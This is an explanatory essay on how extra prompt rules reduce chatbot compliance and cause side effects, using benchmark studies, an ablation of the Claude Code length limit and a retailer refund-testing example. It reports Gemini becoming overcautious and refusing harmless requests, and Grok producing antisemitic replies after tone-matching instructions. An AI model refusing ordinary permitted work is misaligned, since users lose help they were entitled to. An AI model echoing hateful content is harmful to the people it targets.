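Violations of different rules may not be independent. If a model follows each of 20 rules in 98 per cent of its answers, the share of answers that break no rules could be anywhere from 60 per cent, if no answer breaks more than one, to 98 per cent, if the same few answers break them all. To find out which is closer to what happens, Harada and colleagues built ManyIFEval, a test that adds between 1 and 10 compatible rules to the same writing task. The rules cover things like required words, length and punctuation, and programs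 check whether the answers follow them.

According to Kutomanov's summary, GPT-4o followed a rule 94 per cent of the time when it was the only one, and 85 per cent of the time when there were ten. The share of answers that followed every rule fell from 94 to 21 per cent. Multiplying ten rates of 94 per cent together predicts that 54 per cent of answers would follow all ten rules. Using 85 per cent instead predicts 20 per cent, close to the actual 21. Harada and colleagues found the same pattern across six models, using each rule's own rate. At ten rules, their predictions were off by an average of about 2 percentage points when the rates were measured with the rules together, compared with about 34 when each rule was measured alone.

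Adding rules therefore creates more opportunities for a violation and makes the model less likely to follow each rule. An operator who tests every rule separately will see neither effect. In a companion test on program code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines below a maximum length 97 per cent of the time when that was its only style rule, but 2 per cent of the time when it had five others.

The measured rate also depends on the grader. Grading by GPT-4o instead of a program put the share of answers that followed all ten rules at 65.7 per cent, three times the true figure.

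### From 19 requirements to 500

Yang and colleagues used requirements more like those an operator would write. They took some from real prompts, had a model suggest others, and kept those that at least one of three human annotators considered important. This gave them 20 requirements for each of three tasks. One requirement, for example, was to warn travellers about the weather. They then wrote prompts containing 1, 5, 10 or 19 of the requirements and checked the answers with programs and judge models. The judge models agreed with people 95.6 per cent of the time.

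When a prompt contained one requirement, GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3.3 complied 98.7 per cent of the time on average. When it contained 19, average compliance per requirement fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama 3.3. If the violations were independent, GPT-4o would meet all 19 requirements in fewer than 5 per cent of its answers, though the researchers don't report that figure.

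Compliance fell by more than 5 per cent for over a third of the requirements and nearly disappeared for a few. GPT-4o's compliance with a request to use analogies and examples dropped by 81.3 per cent. Some requirements conflicted. For example, a product description that is easy to skim may not meet other formatting requirements. But Yang and colleagues also found large drops without an obvious conflict. If a model follows rules 85 per cent of the time on average, an operator can't assume that it follows the most important rule about that often.

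Eliav's test, reported in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, goes up to 160 rules. Each model wrote a short essay under five fixed rules, including an exact closing sentence and a word-count range, plus a growing list of words to include or avoid. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed every rule. Each percentage is based on 160 answers.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or 160 rules |
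|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Eliav describes the rate as zero by 80 rules for every model, which is nearly true, since only four of the 800 answers were perfect. But a model can follow most of its rules and still rarely give a perfect answer. Sonnet 5 gave perfect answers 93.8 per cent of the time at 10 rules and 23.8 per cent at 40. If violations are independent, those figures correspond to compliance with each rule of 99.4 per cent and about 96.5 per cent. If compliance with each rule had stayed at the 10-rule level, 77 per cent of its answers at 40 rules would have been perfect. Both effects found in ManyIFEval therefore also occur in these much newer models.

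Eliav also moved the whole list of rules from the system prompt to the user's message. With 160 rules, this raised average compliance per rule by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. Bui found that reminders worked better as user messages, but operators who copy that arrangement should test it on the model they use.

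In IFScale, a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, 20 models had to write business reports containing between 10 and 500 prescribed words. Kutomanov reports that the best model included 68 per cent of the words when given 500. Some reasoning models were almost faultless up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while others declined steadily or dropped early. Most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 prescribed words, the models omitted words from the end of the list noticeably more often than words from the beginning, but at the highest numbers the omissions were spread evenly.

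Kutomanov objects that such tests don't isolate a model's capacity for following rules, because all the rules apply to one text and each additional rule makes that text harder to write. Even a writer with a perfect memory would need more skill to work 200 business terms into a coherent report than 20. Kutomanov's own test avoids this difficulty by giving GPT-4o mini a meaningless string of words and a list of substitutions to make. Each substitution replaces one word with another, and none makes the others harder.

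From 642,430 replacements, Kutomanov estimates that the model can follow 37 or 38 substitution rules while making 95 per cent of the replacements correctly. The number falls to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needs replacing. The test covered one small model that is already old, so these figures aren't a limit for current chatbots. It does show that compliance falls as the number of rules grows, even when the rules can't interfere with each other. The 95 per cent is an average for single replacements. If errors are independent, a text with 20 replacements would be entirely correct only 36 per cent of the time.

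### An experiment in which length made no difference

McMillan's experiment appears to contradict all this. Its 1,650 sessions mainly tested whether the layout of an agent's instruction files affects compliance, and McMillan found no detectable effect from file length, rule position, the number of files or a contradictory instruction. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi contrasts this result with vendors' advice to keep the instructions that an agent always loads short.

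The agent added the comment to 60.0 per cent of functions with 25 lines of instructions, 65.2 per cent with 100, 67.7 per cent with 250 and 64.0 per cent with 500. Compliance was 67.7 per cent with the rule at the top of a 250-line file and 61.8 per cent with it at the bottom, a difference that could be due to chance. For length and contradiction, a further statistical analysis favoured no effect over an effect by at least ten to one. The evidence on position and the number of files is weaker and does not rule out differences of up to about 6 percentage points.

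Small drops in compliance with each rule compound when a chatbot has many rules to follow. If a change of layout lowered compliance from 98 to 92 per cent for each of 20 rules, the share of answers that followed all of them would drop from 67 to 19 per cent.

McMillan's longer files contained ordinary programming project material, much of it unrelated to how a function should begin, whereas Eliav's 160 rules all constrained the same short essay. McMillan also checked only the rule about the comment, so the results don't show whether the agent neglected more of the other instructions as the file grew. A long system prompt may therefore do little harm to a simple rule, as long as few of the other instructions affect the same part of the answer.

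The result on contradictions also needs caution, because it measures compliance with only one of the two rules. In those sessions, a second file told the agent not to put such comments inside functions. Compliance with the original rule was 64.1 per cent with the contradiction and 63.7 per cent without it. But every function that obeyed the original rule broke the second one, so the second rule failed about 64 per cent of the time.

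### Word lists and refund policies

The manager is unlikely to ask her chatbot to use 80 prescribed words in one answer, and her rules, unlike those in most of these tests, are conditional. A rule about late refunds matters to someone returning a sofa but not to someone asking about opening hours. If she has 40 rules and three apply to a conversation, the chatbot has to follow only those three. At 98 per cent each, it would follow all three in 94 per cent of such conversations, compared with 45 per cent if all 40 applied. In this respect, the tests with word lists greatly underestimate how well her chatbot would do.

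These tests are also too easy because every rule always applies, so the model never has to work out whether one does. Harada and colleagues deliberately left out conditional rules and rules about meaning, and they warn that their results may not extend to such rules. The retailer's chatbot has to decide whether "the leg isn't right" reports a defect before it can choose the correct refund rule, and it can get this wrong even with only one rule in its prompt.

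Tests that use realistic instructions give mixed results. Kutomanov describes two from 2025. AgentIF took instructions from real agent applications, with an average of 11.9 constraints each, some of them conditional. The best model fully followed fewer than 30 per cent of the instructions. AdvancedIF used 1,645 conversations written by experts, including some that tested the requirements of a system prompt. GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9 per cent of cases, averaged over the test's three kinds of conversation. The gap between the two results probably reflects differences in models and materials as much as how well models follow rules in general. Judge models did at least part of the marking, and the one in AdvancedIF agreed only moderately with human experts, scoring 0.723 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

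Models seem to obey some kinds of rules more reliably than others. Mittal (2026) gave models formatting rules together with a second task, such as a chain of arithmetic problems. Compliance fell by 2 to 21 per cent overall. It fell most, by up to 50 per cent, for rules about how an answer must end, and hardly at all for prohibitions. The rules could also reduce performance on the task, and one model's accuracy on arithmetic dropped from 93 to 27 per cent. If this carries over to customer service, a model will probably obey the refund rule's "do not promise a refund" even in a crowded prompt, but is more likely to break a rule that every reply must end with a link to the returns page.

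Word lists are therefore most informative about rules that apply to every reply, such as those on tone, length, greetings and forbidden phrases. These rules all have to be met in the same few sentences, much as Eliav's did. If the retailer has 20 of them, each with 98 per cent compliance, about a third of its replies will break at least one, even before counting errors about the refund policy. Most of those violations will be trivial, and the manager may decide to accept a missing greeting. She can't treat a wrongly promised refund the same way, so a single compliance figure for all her rules would be of little use to her.

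## How a fix for one error causes another

A compliance rate measures how often the chatbot follows a rule, but not what else the rule has changed. With the manager's rule in place, the furniture retailer's chatbot might correctly refuse every late refund but also start telling customers that they can't exchange a faulty sofa. Such regressions can happen because the model reads the rule in every conversation, including unrelated ones.

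An error that appears after a rule is added may have another cause, such as a help article edited in the same week or a model update from the vendor. The usual way to find out is an ablation, which means removing only that rule and running the same conversations again.

### Rules that apply where they shouldn't

The blunt version of the refund rule would have turned away the customer with the cracked frame. Google made a far more public mistake of this kind in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot produced inaccurate pictures of people. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for a picture of football players, for example. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those for people in a particular historical setting. Over time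 the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Michigan Public (2024) reports that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better launch processes and more thorough testing. The case is a well-known example of overcorrection but weak evidence about written rules, because the "tuning" Raghavan describes could mean retraining, instructions or both, and he describes no experiment that separates them.

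*Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) gives an example involving an agent's working instructions. The researchers used software to adapt a programming agent to one type of task after another. One type required writing a test that exposes a bug. The adapted agent wrote the test, checked that it failed before a fix and passed afterwards, and then undid the fix. This procedure is sensible when only the test is wanted, but on a task that required the fix itself, the last step would remove the answer.

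Some side effects are harder to trace to the wording of a rule. *Trace2Skill* (2026) tracked a spreadsheet agent's results as patches accumulated in its instructions. At one step, 57 tasks went from wrong to right and 21 from right to wrong. At another, 26 improved and 46 got worse. The researchers inspected the changes and found that most of the improvements were related to the new patch, but the new failures usually were not.

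Part of this may be chance, because an agent's behavior varies from run to run, so some tasks would change even without a patch. But chance should produce about as many improvements as failures. It would very rarely produce a split as uneven as 57 to 21, so that patch almost certainly helped. A split as uneven as 26 to 46 would come up by chance about one time in 40, which is less convincing because that step was picked from a series of ten or more.

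### Rules that contradict each other

A new rule can also be sound on its own but conflict with an existing one. *HarnessX* (2026) describes software that looked for failures in a telecom support agent and added reminders to the agent's prompt, one in each of five consecutive rounds. Compliance rose from 89.5 to 100 per cent, then slipped to 94.7 per cent as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. A reviewing model detected that all five changes were of the same kind but approved a sixth reminder anyway, and compliance dropped to 80.7 per cent.

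The software was supposed to reject any change that broke a task the agent could already do. But it counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded, which is much more lenient than pass^k. If an agent's chance of success on a task falls from 95 to 70 per cent, it will still succeed at least once in two attempts 91 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.3^2$). Each reminder could therefore make the agent a little less reliable on many tasks without being rejected.

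The researchers attribute the drop to conflicts between reminders, based on the agent's traces. The agent recovered two rounds later, when the software replaced all the reminders with a different kind of change. That fits their explanation, but because the software replaced them all at once, the recovery can't show which reminders conflicted, or whether the sixth was simply a bad one.

The retailer could have the same problem with instructions that look compatible. "Always offer an unhappy customer a solution" conflicts with "do not promise a refund" only when an unhappy customer writes on day 45 and will accept nothing but a refund. The model can then follow only one of the two rules, and it may follow the other with the next customer.

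In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured such conflicts on a larger scale, in programming. They had six models each write 542 short programs and revise every program seven times, with instructions to preserve what already worked. They reran the original tests after each revision. Depending on the model, between 40 and 73 per cent of the programs lost behaviour that had been correct.

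Ma and colleagues examined 384 failures by hand and found that new code incompatible with an earlier requirement was a more common cause than a model losing track of the requirement. Quality fell most when the models had to add checks for invalid input or accept more kinds of input. A check meant to reject invalid input can easily reject valid input too, much as a refund rule can affect customers it wasn't meant for. But these models were rewriting an increasingly complicated program, while a chatbot given a new rule only reads one more instruction, so the results are weak evidence of how often a new rule causes errors.

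### Looking for conflicts before customers do

An operator can find some contradictions by reading the prompt. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) did this systematically for three programming agents. Mason first divided Claude Code's 1,490-line prompt into 56 blocks and labeled each by topic and by whether it required, prohibited, or only advised something. Mason then compared blocks on the same topic and found 21 problems.

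Four of the 21 problems were direct contradictions. A general section told the agent to always use its to-do list, while the instructions for saving finished code told it never to. Another 13 were rules that the prompt repeated in slightly different words. A repeated rule does no harm while the copies agree, but somebody may later edit one and forget the rest. According to Mason, software could have found 20 of the 21 by comparing the labels and wording, without a language model.

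The prompt for Google's Gemini CLI, another programming agent, contained two conflicting rules. One required a sentence of explanation before every tool call. The other limited the output to fewer than three lines and ruled out routine narration of tool use. On any task with several tool calls, the agent had to break one of them.

Mason also had ten language models read the Claude Code prompt in turn and note anything interesting. Each model was given the notes of those before it. Shorter runs on the other two prompts brought the total to 152 findings, at a cost of 27 cents. In October 2026 Mason published a correction. Nobody had recorded whether each finding was right, and the models couldn't confirm earlier findings because they had been told not to repeat them, so the 152 findings are best treated as a list of things to check.

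Mason examined the text of the prompts, not the agents' behavior. A person would probably read the ban on to-do lists as an exception to the general rule, and the model may well do the same. A contradiction in a prompt is therefore a plausible cause of errors, but someone has to run the agent to find out whether it causes any.

The retailer's manager can manage the checking if she does it each time she adds a rule. Forty rules make 780 pairs ($40 \times 39 / 2$), but a forty-first adds only 40 more. She may still miss a conflict among three rules. "Quote the relevant policy in full", "list the customer's options" and "keep replies under 80 words" might be compatible in pairs but impossible to follow all at once. She also can't check her rules against any instructions the platform hides from her.

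### The Claude Code length limit

A rule that fixes one fault can also remove something useful, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Code in April 2026. The company's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote much more than the previous one. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the extra text makes the model better at hard problems but also uses more tokens. The company tried to shorten the model's output through training, product changes, and a new line in the system prompt. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail.

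Anthropic tested the new prompt line for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating complaints about quality, the company then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

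This is better evidence than most companies give, because it comes from an ablation. The ablation shows that the line did harm in that prompt, but not how. Anthropic says the line hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, so it might have been less harmful elsewhere. A likely explanation is that the text between tool calls was useful to the model itself, since that text stays in its input and 25 words leave little room for working out a plan. The exception may also have been too narrow, since it was worded to cover final responses and not the text between tool calls. Anthropic reports no test of either explanation.

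Two of the three faults in Anthropic's report had nothing to do with written rules.

| Change | When it affected users | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | A setting that traded too much quality for speed |
| Earlier reasoning cleared after an hour's inactivity | 26 March to 10 April | A bug that repeated the clearing at every later turn |
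| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | A written rule |

The length limits can't have caused the problems users complained about before 16 April. The bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive and led it to choose odd tools, so users could easily have thought it was ignoring their instructions. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems.

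Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing what each line does by removing it. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. Changes that might make the model less capable will go to a few users first and get a longer trial. More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

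A support team that shortens its chatbot's replies takes a similar risk. If the manager limits replies to 40 words because customers have complained about rambling, the chatbot may leave out the required question about whether the sofa has a defect. Some refund decisions would then be wrong.

### A rule written for another model

Anthropic introduced the length limits because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but it also applied them to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6's score on the same evaluation dropped, even though that model was less prone to wordiness. Anthropic has since added guidance for its programming agents that a change meant for one model should apply only to that model.

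McMillan found that two neighbouring models reacted differently to the same material. Opus 4.6 produced no code in 5 of 150 sessions. On the same tasks, Opus 4.7 asked a clarifying question instead of writing code in 38 of 150 sessions. Opus 4.7 ran on a newer version of Claude Code that also made the model reason more, so the change of model alone may not account for the difference.

A rule such as "If anything is unclear, ask before you start" might have improved the results with Opus 4.6 but would probably have been a nuisance with Opus 4.7, which already stopped to ask in a quarter of the sessions. Operators whose vendor chooses the model can run into this problem when the vendor switches models, even if their instructions stay the same. A rule that stopped an old model from apologizing too much could make its replacement sound curt, and nobody at the retailer would connect the new complaints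 with a rule that had worked for a year.

### Grok's sixteen hours

Rules about tone carry a different risk because they apply to every reply and can change its content as well as its style. This happened to xAI's Grok in July 2025, when the chatbot praised Hitler on the social network X in the incident behind the "MechaHitler" meme. According to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*, it also suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online.

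Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software that feeds Grok brought back a set of old instructions. They remained active for 16 hours. xAI noticed the offensive replies on the morning of 8 July, ran ablations, and identified three passages as responsible. They told Grok to

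- "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct;
- understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response;
- reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging, and not repeat what the post already said.

xAI said these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases to make replies more engaging. The instruction to match the tone of a post was especially harmful because it led Grok to prioritize agreeing with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over responding responsibly or refusing. xAI removed the old instructions, restructured the system, and published the new prompt.

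These lines resemble corrections that a company might write for a chatbot that sounds evasive, stiff or repetitive. Nobody had added them to fix an error that week, though, so the case isn't strictly a failed correction. If the retailer told its chatbot to match each customer's tone, friendly customers would get friendlier replies and abusive ones might get abuse. In both cases, the chatbot would be following the rule as written.

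xAI's explanation is stronger than Google's, since the company says it tested the lines by experiment. It published no figures, however, and other instructions may have contributed. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend. One new line told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and another to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Neither is among the three passages that xAI blamed. They are plausible causes, while the three passages are causes that xAI says it has demonstrated.

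### Forgetting without retraining

Each of these cases concerns a single product, and a company that found no side effects would have had no reason to publish. Experiments that follow a system through a series of changes give a better idea of how large the effect is. In *Harness Continual Learning*, Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the term "harness-level forgetting" for a regression caused by an update to the harness while the model's weights stay the same. The harness here includes prompts, memories, tools and the rules for choosing between them.

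The researchers gave a model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, four sets of reasoning problems in turn. After each set, software proposed changes to the harness. Before accepting a change, it tested the new version on 80 saved examples from each earlier set and counted the losses:

$$D = \sum_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\big[q(H,a)=1 \text{ and } q(H',a)=0\big]$$

Here $A$ is the collection of saved examples, $H$ is the current harness, $H'$ is the proposed one, and $q$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bold 1 adds one to the count when the condition in brackets is true, so $D$ is the number of examples that the current harness gets right and the proposed one gets wrong. Kang and colleagues varied how many of these losses the software allowed in one update.

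| Losses allowed per update | Final average score (%) | Average forgetting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.25 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 63.46 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 62.04 | 2.00 |
| No limit | 60.13 | 3.45 |

Forgetting is the average drop from a system's best score on an earlier set to its final score on that set. This measure would show a small drop even if no update did harm, because the best of several scores is usually slightly lucky. But luck wouldn't explain why forgetting rose steadily as the limit became looser. The strictest limit didn't give the best final score, presumably because it blocked some useful changes along with the harmful ones.

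The size of the effect depends heavily on the system. With a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, forgetting averaged only 0.40 per cent without any limit, so the strict limit prevented almost no forgetting, and it lowered the final score from 76.10 to 70.65 per cent. With a small model that did simulated household chores, forgetting was 10.94 per cent without a limit and 2.64 per cent with the strict one. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), the worst losses ranged from 4.0 to 34.7 per cent, depending on which part of the harness changed.

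These experiments show that a system can get worse at old tasks while its model stays the same. They don't isolate the effect of written rules, because the updates also changed stored examples, skills and tools. An operator who adds one sentence to a settings page makes a much smaller change.

### When extra rules do no measurable harm

Not every added rule causes trouble. McMillan's agent followed its rule about as often with long instruction files as with short ones. *Harness^2* (2026) found that accumulated instructions can even help slightly. When the researchers removed the prompt text that an agent had built up, its average score on programming, web and office tasks fell from 80.8 to 79.3, with declines in all three areas.

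Studies of the instruction files that programmers write for their agents have also had conflicting results. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites one in which agents with such a file finished faster and used fewer tokens. In another, the files did not consistently help agents solve more tasks and raised the cost by more than 20 per cent.

Much of this difference probably depends on whether the rules affect the same decision. McMillan's longer files mostly covered other matters, whereas the telecom agent's reminders all affected the same conversations. *HarnessX* provides further evidence from the research tasks in GAIA. When all tasks shared one harness, the agent's score peaked at 73.8 per cent but had fallen to 49.5 per cent after 15 rounds of changes. When the software kept separate versions for different groups of tasks, the score reached 87.4 per cent and did not decline. The researchers measured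 both scores on the tasks they had used to make the changes, so gains might be smaller on new tasks, but the contrast is large. Some platforms offer a simple form of this separation by letting an operator restrict a rule to certain customers or topics.

Having someone review the rules may also help. In *TransHarness* (2026), a programming agent solved 73.2 per cent of its tasks with its original harness. It solved 67.3 per cent with fourteen unreviewed interventions and 76.4 per cent with seven reviewed ones. Because the number of interventions and the review changed together, the comparison can't show which mattered more. Interventions that corrected the agent directly and took effect early caused the most regressions, in 17.7 per cent of runs.

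Whether a fix looks harmless can also depend on what the researchers counted. *TransHarness* compared runs of the same tasks before and after automatic changes. One method, Self-Harness, turned failure into success in 13.3 per cent of the comparisons and success into failure in 13.0 per cent. The average score hardly moved, so anyone who looked only at the average would have concluded that the changes did nothing.

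Much of the movement between success and failure in those figures could be random. If an agent has a 73 per cent chance of solving every task, and someone runs it twice with identical instructions, it will succeed the first time and fail the second on about 20 per cent of tasks ($0.73 \times 0.27$). Real agents are more consistent than that, since they nearly always solve some tasks and nearly always fail others. The manager can't tell how much of the movement a rule caused unless she also knows how much occurs without it.

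She also has to decide which changes matter. If her rule prevents ten wrong refunds a month and causes two wrong refusals, the chatbot makes eight fewer mistakes. But the ten refunds would have cost the shop money, while the two refusals break its promise to repay customers with cracked frames.

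## Testing a rule before and after release

The manager at the furniture retailer is choosing between two rules, "Never offer a refund after 30 days" and the longer version with an exception for defects. She can't tell from the wording how many defect claims the first will refuse or how many late refunds the second will allow, so she has to run both and count.

### Replaying the failed conversation

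She starts with the conversation that exposed the error. She gives the model everything it had received up to the point where it promised the refund, including the help article passages, and has it write that reply 50 times with the old instructions and 50 times with the new ones. She leaves out the customer's later messages because they respond to a promise that the chatbot may no longer make. If the chatbot has a refund tool, she also needs a dummy version so that the test doesn't pay out real money.

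She already knows that the old instructions failed, but she still needs the runs with them to see how often they fail, which may be only rarely. If they produce the promise in 20 of 50 runs, a useless rule would pass a single trial 60 per cent of the time, so one success proves little, but it would almost never pass 50 in a row. If they produce the promise in only 1 run of 50, even 50 clean replies are weak evidence, because a useless rule would pass all 50 about 36 per cent of the time.

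### Three sets of test cases

The replay tests the rule against only one customer's wording. To see how the rule works for other customers, the manager needs three sets of test conversations.

One set of test cases covers late returns, where the rule should apply. The cases should vary as customers do: sofas and settees, day 31 and day 200, people who accept the first answer and people who ask three times. Real messages from the logs, with names removed, are better than invented ones, because a person who invents 200 messages tends to write the same few over and over.

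Another group of test cases consists of near misses, which resemble late returns but to which the rule should not apply. These include the customer whose frame cracks in the eighth month and the one who sent a sofa back on day 20 and is still waiting for the refund on day 40.

The last is a random sample of ordinary traffic, including questions about delivery and opening hours. It is meant to catch side effects that nobody anticipated. A chatbot does many things right without being told to, and these behaviors are less stable than those specified in its instructions. When Yang and colleagues varied which requirements a prompt contained, compliance with omitted requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as compliance with included ones.

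The ordinary sample can't replace the near misses. If defect claims make up 2.5 per cent of all conversations, a random 200 will contain about five of them. If a rule makes the chatbot wrongly refuse 15.5 per cent of defect claims, the chatbot will still handle all five correctly 43 per cent of the time. No collection can catch an error that its cases don't cover, as Anthropic found with the length limit that passed weeks of tests.

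For each case, the manager writes down beforehand what an acceptable reply must do and must not do. She should also set some cases aside while she works on the wording. If she keeps editing the rule until it passes the same 200 cases, its score on them will overstate how well it works on others.

### The retailer's results

Suppose that the retailer now belongs to a chain whose shops share one chatbot. The chain gets 20,000 late-return conversations and 5,000 defect conversations a month. The manager runs the old instructions and both rules on the same 200 late returns and the same 200 near misses, all of them defect claims to keep the arithmetic simple. (All these figures are invented, and the ordinary sample shows no change.)

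| | Old instructions | Blunt rule | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds wrongly promised, out of 200 late returns | 18 | 2 | 3 |
| Defect claims wrongly refused, out of 200 | 3 | 31 | 4 |
| Expected wrong promises a month | 1,800 | 200 | 300 |
| Expected wrong refusals a month | 75 | 775 | 100 |
| Expected errors a month | 1,875 | 975 | 400 |

Each monthly figure is the error rate in the test multiplied by the number of such conversations. For example, 18 out of 200 is 9 per cent, and 9 per cent of 20,000 is 1,800.

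The blunt rule cuts total errors by 48 per cent, but it raises the number of wrongly refused defect claims from 75 to 775 a month. The total still falls because late returns outnumber defect claims by four to one, so the improvement on late returns outweighs the harm to defect claims. The test has equal numbers of each, so its error total rises instead, from 21 in 400 cases under the old instructions to 33 under the blunt rule.

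The choice between these sums depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let a wrong refusal be $w$ times as bad as a wrong promise. The blunt rule is then worse than no rule if

$$200 + 775w > 1{,}800 + 75w$$

which is true when $w$ is more than about 2.3. A customer who has to live with a broken sofa because a chatbot misquoted the policy could easily be that much worse than an undeserved refund. The rewritten rule avoids most of this difficulty. It beats the old instructions unless a wrong refusal is more than 60 times as bad as a wrong promise.

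### Counting the cases that changed

Because the manager ran every version on the same cases, she can compare the results case by case. Of the 200 defect claims, 168 were right under both the old instructions and the blunt rule, and 2 were wrong under both. With the rule, 29 cases that had been right became wrong and 1 that had been wrong became right, so errors rose from 3 to 31.

Only the 30 cases that changed say anything about the rule's effect. If the rule made no difference, each of these would be as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 29 to 1 would come up about once in 17 million tries. (Statisticians call this McNemar's test.)

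The comparison is even more useful when the totals are close. With the rewritten rule, the chatbot wrongly refused 4 defect claims, compared with 3 under the old instructions. The 4 might be the same 3 customers plus one more, or the new rule might have fixed all 3 errors and caused 4 others. In the second case, the manager has four new failures to read, and they may share a problem she can fix.

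The manager can run the old instructions twice and count the differences to find out how many cases change by chance alone. If 4 cases change in each direction between identical runs, she shouldn't treat a 5 to 4 split after a rule change as evidence that the rule had an effect.

Mulian and colleagues published such a comparison for the revised prompts of IBM's agent, on 204 website tasks. The last column below gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the new prompts had made no difference.

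| Model | Solved before and after | Newly solved | Newly failed | Odds by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 10 | 1 | 1 in 85 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72 | 12 | 4 | 1 in 13 |
| Mistral Medium | 74 | 8 | 2 | 1 in 9 |

The new prompts probably helped GPT-4o. The other two models improved by more than would be expected from chance, but not by enough to be sure that the prompts helped. Tasks also appear to have been counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, since the counts match the scores calculated that way. As with the telecom agent's reminders, counting this leniently can hide a loss of reliability.

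### What a clean result allows

Suppose the rewritten rule had produced no wrong promises at all in 200 late returns. The true error rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, one asks at what rate $p$ a run of $n$ clean cases would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5 per cent on the error rate after 200 cases without an error, so the chatbot could still be making up to 300 wrong promises a month among 20,000 late returns. To lower that limit to 20 a month, the manager would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

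The cases also have to be independent. Running 10 conversations 20 times each produces 200 results, but they cover only ten ways of asking.

The same caution applies to small counts above zero. With 3 wrong promises in 200 cases, the 95 per cent range for the true rate runs from about 0.3 to 4.3 per cent. The table's 300 wrong promises a month could therefore be as few as about 60 or as many as about 860. The manager can be confident that both rules beat the old instructions on late returns, but 200 cases are too few to show whether the rule with 2 errors is really better than the rule with 3.

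### Judge models that miss errors, or invent them

Testing three versions of the instructions on three sets of 200 cases produces 1,800 conversations, all of which must be checked for wrong replies. At two minutes each, that would take a person 60 hours, so many teams use a second language model instead.

A program can do some of this checking more reliably. The system records whether an agent called the refund tool, for example, though a promise made in words leaves no such record. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, used records of agents' actions to check its judge model. Where the researchers had a list of the actions a task required, a program could look for extra ones, and it confirmed over 89 per cent of the judge's findings that an agent had taken an unnecessary or forbidden action.

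The judge model needs the retailer's policy as well as the rule under test. A judge given only "Never offer a refund after 30 days" would mark all 31 wrong refusals as correct.

A judge model can miss many errors even when it has the policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several ways of grading tau²-bench conversations with human reviewers' verdicts. The judge model passed 39.9 per cent of the conversations people had failed, and failed only 1.8 per cent of those people had passed. Adding the full policy document to its prompt changed little. In 53 conversations, people found the agent's commitments incorrect. Four judge set-ups caught between 6 and 9 of these, whereas the benchmark's own scoring caught 40.

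Other judges err in the opposite direction. For *PROBE* (2026), two of the researchers checked 207 of a judge's verdicts on whether an agent had broken a particular policy. They found violations in 20 per cent of the cases, while the judge reported them in 77 per cent. The judge missed only 4 real violations, but 121 of those it reported, about three in four, were false. An operator can't assume in advance which way their judge will err.

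*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports better results. Its judge worked from notes listing what each conversation had to achieve, and the researchers took the majority verdict of several runs. The judge's agreement with a human rater, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84 to 0.92, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a good reason to write down the acceptable reply for each case before the test.

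Accuracy alone is a poor guide to a judge's quality. In *Beyond Task Completion*, a manual check of 150 assessments found a respectable 89.3 per cent of them accurate. But the rewritten rule wrongly refused only 4 defect claims in 200, so a judge that passed every reply would be 98 per cent accurate while missing all four wrongful refusals.

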